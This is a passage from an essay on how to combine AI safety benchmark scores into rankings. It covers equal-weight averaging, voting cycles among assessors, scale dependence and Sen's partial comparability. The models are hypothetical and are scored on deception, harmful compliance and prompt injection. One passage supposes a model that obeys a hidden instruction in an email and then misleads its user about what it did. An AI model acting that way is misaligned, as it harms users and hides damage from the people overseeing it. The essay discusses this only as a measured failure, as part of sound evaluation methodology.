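Averaging gives each of the six tests a weight of one sixth, so a one-point improvement in overconfidence on academic questions exactly offsets a one-point decline on dual-use biology, knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Three of the tests concern some form of honesty, so honesty makes up half of the index and biology a sixth. The tests also measure different kinds of quantities. The overconfidence test compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy, which isn't a share of failed trials.

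The Center for AI Safety justifies its dashboard by saying that it runs the same tests on every model itself, which makes the results comparable. That is a good reason to trust a comparison of two models on one test, but it doesn't explain why a point on one test should count as much as a point on another. The newsletter gives no other reason for averaging the scores.

Equal weights are a judgment about which dangers matter, just as unequal weights are, though the Center could reply that unequal weights would be even harder to defend because the judgment would be more obvious. In terms of expected harm, equal weights mean that the frequency of each situation multiplied by the harm of one failure is the same for all six tests, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

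An average also hides how a model scored on each test. A model could average 33.6 by scoring 33.6 on all six tests, or by scoring 100 on two, 1.6 on a third and 0 on the other three. Readers who see all six scores can apply their own weights.

### Three people, three sets of weights

Suppose three assessors have to agree on one ranking of A, B and C. Ines holds the weights 5, 1, 1, Omar holds 1, 1, 1 and Ruth holds 1, 1, 3. Each of them gets a complete ranking without difficulty:

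- Ines: A, B, C
- Omar: B, C, A
- Ruth: C, A, B

If they vote, Ines and Ruth put A above B, Ines and Omar put B above C, and Omar and Ruth put C above A. The criteria produced this same cycle at the start. The weights removed it there, but the votes of the people who chose the weights now form it again. Arrow's theorem now applies to any rule that uses only the assessors' rankings.

Some of this disagreement may be about facts. If Ruth is thinking of email agents and Ines of chatbots, they should produce a separate ranking for each product. If they disagree about how often people make harmful requests, they can look at usage records. The disagreement that remains will be about how bad each kind of failure is.

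Kuhn's point that a criterion such as simplicity is ambiguous suggests a more optimistic response. If safety criteria are ambiguous too, assessors who end up with a cycle could check whether a slightly different judgment would have been just as reasonable.

With three assessors and three models, the cycle disappears if any one assessor swaps two neighbouring models in their order. But two of the six possible swaps put A first, two put B first and two put C first, so the winner depends on the swap. Suppose Omar raises his weight for harmful compliance from 1 to 1.2. His order changes from B, C, A to B, A, C, and the majority order becomes A, B, C. If Ruth instead lowers her weight for prompt injection from 3 to 2, her order becomes C, B, A, and the majority order becomes B, C, A.

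So room for interpretation can get the assessors out of a cycle, but it doesn't tell them which ranking to publish. It also lets them cheat. They know the results by the time they discover a cycle, so an assessor who favours one developer could find a reason to make the revision that helps it. Publishers fix the rule in advance to prevent this. Assessors could agree beforehand on who will reconsider and in what order, but whoever is chosen would then have a good deal of power over the result.

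### Averaging the weights

The assessors could instead average their weights and use the averages to rank the models. Adding the weights gives the same order as averaging them, and the sums are 7, 3 and 5. With these weights, the totals are 197 for A, 198 for B and 248 for C, so A narrowly ranks first.

This can't produce a cycle, because it ends with a single set of weights. But Omar would describe the same opinion if he wrote 10, 10, 10 instead of 1, 1, 1, since only the ratios affect his ranking. Before adding the weights, the assessors have to agree on how to scale them:

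| How each assessor scales their weights | Sum of the weights | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception counts 1 | 7, 3, 5 | 197 | 198 | 248 | A, B, C |
| Harmful compliance counts 1 | 3, 2.2, 4.2 | 153.0 | 151.6 | 145.6 | C, B, A |
| Prompt injection counts 1 | 6.33, 2.33, 3 | 136.3 | 132.7 | 200.0 | B, A, C |
| The three weights add up to 1 | 1.25, 0.68, 1.08 | 43.1 | 41.9 | 48.7 | B, A, C |

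Any of the three models can come first without any assessor changing their mind. The original weights seemed neutral only because all three assessors happened to give deception a weight of 1.

Combining assessors' severity weights raises the problem of comparing criteria again, except that the assessors now need a common scale for their opinions. They could get one by estimating harm in a shared unit such as money. An assessor who thinks every failure costs ten times what the others estimate will then have far more influence on the average. That is reasonable if the assessors are estimating a fact and each has evidence. It is harder to accept if the weights express values, because assessors could gain influence by exaggerating.

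Taking the geometric mean of the assessors' weights for each criterion gives 1.71, 1 and 1.44, and the order is B, A, C however each assessor scales their weights. But this method can overrule a unanimous opinion. Suppose one assessor's weights are 10, 1 and 0.1 and another's are 0.1, 1 and 10. The first assessor's weights give A a total of 42 and B 52.8, and the second's give A 230.1 and B 290.4, so both think A is safer. The geometric means are 1, 1 and 1, which give A 51 and B 42, so the method ranks B as safer.

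Adding weights never reverses a unanimous ranking. If every assessor's total is lower for A than for B, the sum of their totals is also lower for A, whatever scales they use. The assessors can therefore choose this method, which respects unanimity but depends on scale, or the other, which doesn't depend on scale but can violate unanimity.

### Ranges instead of exact weights

Assessors who can't agree on exact weights may still agree that some weights are unreasonable. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, studied a similar problem in economics. Earlier work had assumed that people's well-being is either fully comparable or not comparable at all. Sen observed that many ordinary judgments need something in between, and he developed a continuum of assumptions connecting the two extremes.

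Roberts explains that Sen limits how far one person's scale can stretch relative to another's. One option ranks above another only if it has the higher total for every combination of scales within that limit.

Let *r* be the largest allowed ratio between any two severity weights. If *r* is 1, all weights are equal and models are ranked by the plain sum of their safety scores. If *r* has no limit, one model can be ranked above another only if it does better on every criterion.

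B ranks above A for a given *r* if it scores better even under the weights that are worst for B. B leads A by 20 points on deception and trails by 3 on harmful compliance and 8 on prompt injection, so the worst weights for B are 1 for deception and *r* for the other two. B still scores better if 3*r* + 8*r* is less than 20, which means *r* must be below 20/11, or about 1.82. In general, one model ranks above another if *r* is smaller than the sum of its leads divided by the sum of its deficits. The limit is 22/16, or about 1.38, for B against C, and 22/19, or about 1.16, for C against A.

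| Largest ratio between two weights | What the publisher can rank |
|---|---|
| Below 1.16 | B above C, C above A |
| From 1.16 to below 1.375 | B above A and C |
| From 1.375 to below 1.82 | B above A |
| 1.82 or more | Nothing |

The ranking gradually loses comparisons as the publisher becomes less certain about the weights, but the remaining comparisons are always transitive. If B does less harm than C under every permitted set of weights, and C does less than A, then B does less than A under all of them.

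These limits are narrow, since a publisher who thinks one kind of failure might be twice as bad as another can't rank any of the three models. But the range can surround weights that aren't equal. If the publisher's best estimate is 5, 1, 1, multiplying every harmful compliance rate by 5 before applying the formula gives a range around that estimate. A then ranks above B only if *r* is below 1.15, but A ranks above C for *r* up to 4.3, and B ranks above C for *r* up to 5.4. A publisher whose weights might be wrong by a factor of four can therefore say that C is the least safe of the three, but can't choose between A and B.

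Sen's method also suits the three assessors. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, describes Sen's weights as an unknown point within a cone, meaning a set that contains every mixture of its members. The assessors' three sets of weights and all mixtures of them form such a cone, so the method ranks one model above another whenever Ines, Omar and Ruth all do. They don't all agree on the order of any two of A, B and C, but all three rank model X, whose rates are 39%, 20% and 24%, below each of the others. Dominance alone would rank X below C but not below A or B.

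Some publishers need a complete ranking anyway. Roberts suggests that they assign probabilities to the possible weights and rank the models by their expected totals. He also sees merit in a compromise where the publisher ranks two models only when one is probably better, and leaves them unranked when the odds are close.

The compromise needs a high threshold for "probably". Suppose a publisher thinks that Ines, Omar and Ruth are equally likely to be right. Then each of these claims has a probability of two thirds: A is safer than B, B is safer than C, and C is safer than A. If the publisher accepts any claim with a probability above 60%, the cycle returns. With three models, only a threshold above two thirds guarantees that there are no cycles, for the same reason that requiring a large enough majority of criteria rules them out. With ten models, the threshold has to be above 90%.

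### Harms that don't simply add up

Adding expected harms assumes that each failure does the same damage whatever other failures the model is prone to. That may be false for the three criteria in the running example. A model that obeys a hidden instruction in an email does more harm if it then misleads its user about what it did, because nobody will know to repair the damage. Yu and colleagues note that engineering risk assessments account for such dependencies and that AI safety benchmarks usually don't.

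A publisher can add a term for such combinations. If failures on deception and prompt injection are independent, A fails in both ways 30% × 20% = 6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for B and 1.9% for C. Suppose each percentage point of joint failure adds 2 to a model's total. Under the weights 5, 1, 1, A's total rises from 55 to 67 and B's from 58 to 63.6, so B takes first place.

The new rule still meets Arrow's other conditions, because each model's total depends only on its own results. But it needs more information, because A's separate failure rates would allow it to fail both ways in anywhere from 0% to 20% of conversations. Evaluators would have to test for both failures in the same conversations. The number of weights also grows quickly, since ten criteria have 45 pairs and each pair might have its own interaction.

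### Failures without an exchange rate

Some people would reject any weight for deception, however carefully estimated. They might mean that deception always matters more than the other failures, which would make it a dictator in Arrow's sense.

They might instead mean that deception can't be compared with other failures at all, which leaves only ranking by dominance. This position is coherent, but few people hold it consistently. One model might give one more deceptive answer per million conversations than another, while the other gives instructions for making weapons a thousand times more often. Someone who can choose between them has accepted that a comparison is possible, at least in extreme cases.

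Pivato makes a similar argument about people. If Zara and her family are healthy and safe while Juan's family is suffering in a concentration camp, few would dispute that Zara is better off, whichever theory of well-being they prefer. It is much harder to say who is better off when their circumstances are roughly equal. He thinks crude comparisons are enough for many public decisions, such as whether to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a plague. He also cites Sen and the philosophers Bernard Williams and Isaac Levi, who argued that a complete ranking may be neither possible nor necessary.

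A publisher can respect part of the objection by setting a minimum weight for deception but no maximum. Suppose the assessors refuse to say exactly how much worse deception is, but agree that a percentage point of deception is at least three times as bad as a percentage point of either other failure. B then does less harm than C, and C less than A, under every set of weights that fits this statement, so the assessors can still rank all three models.
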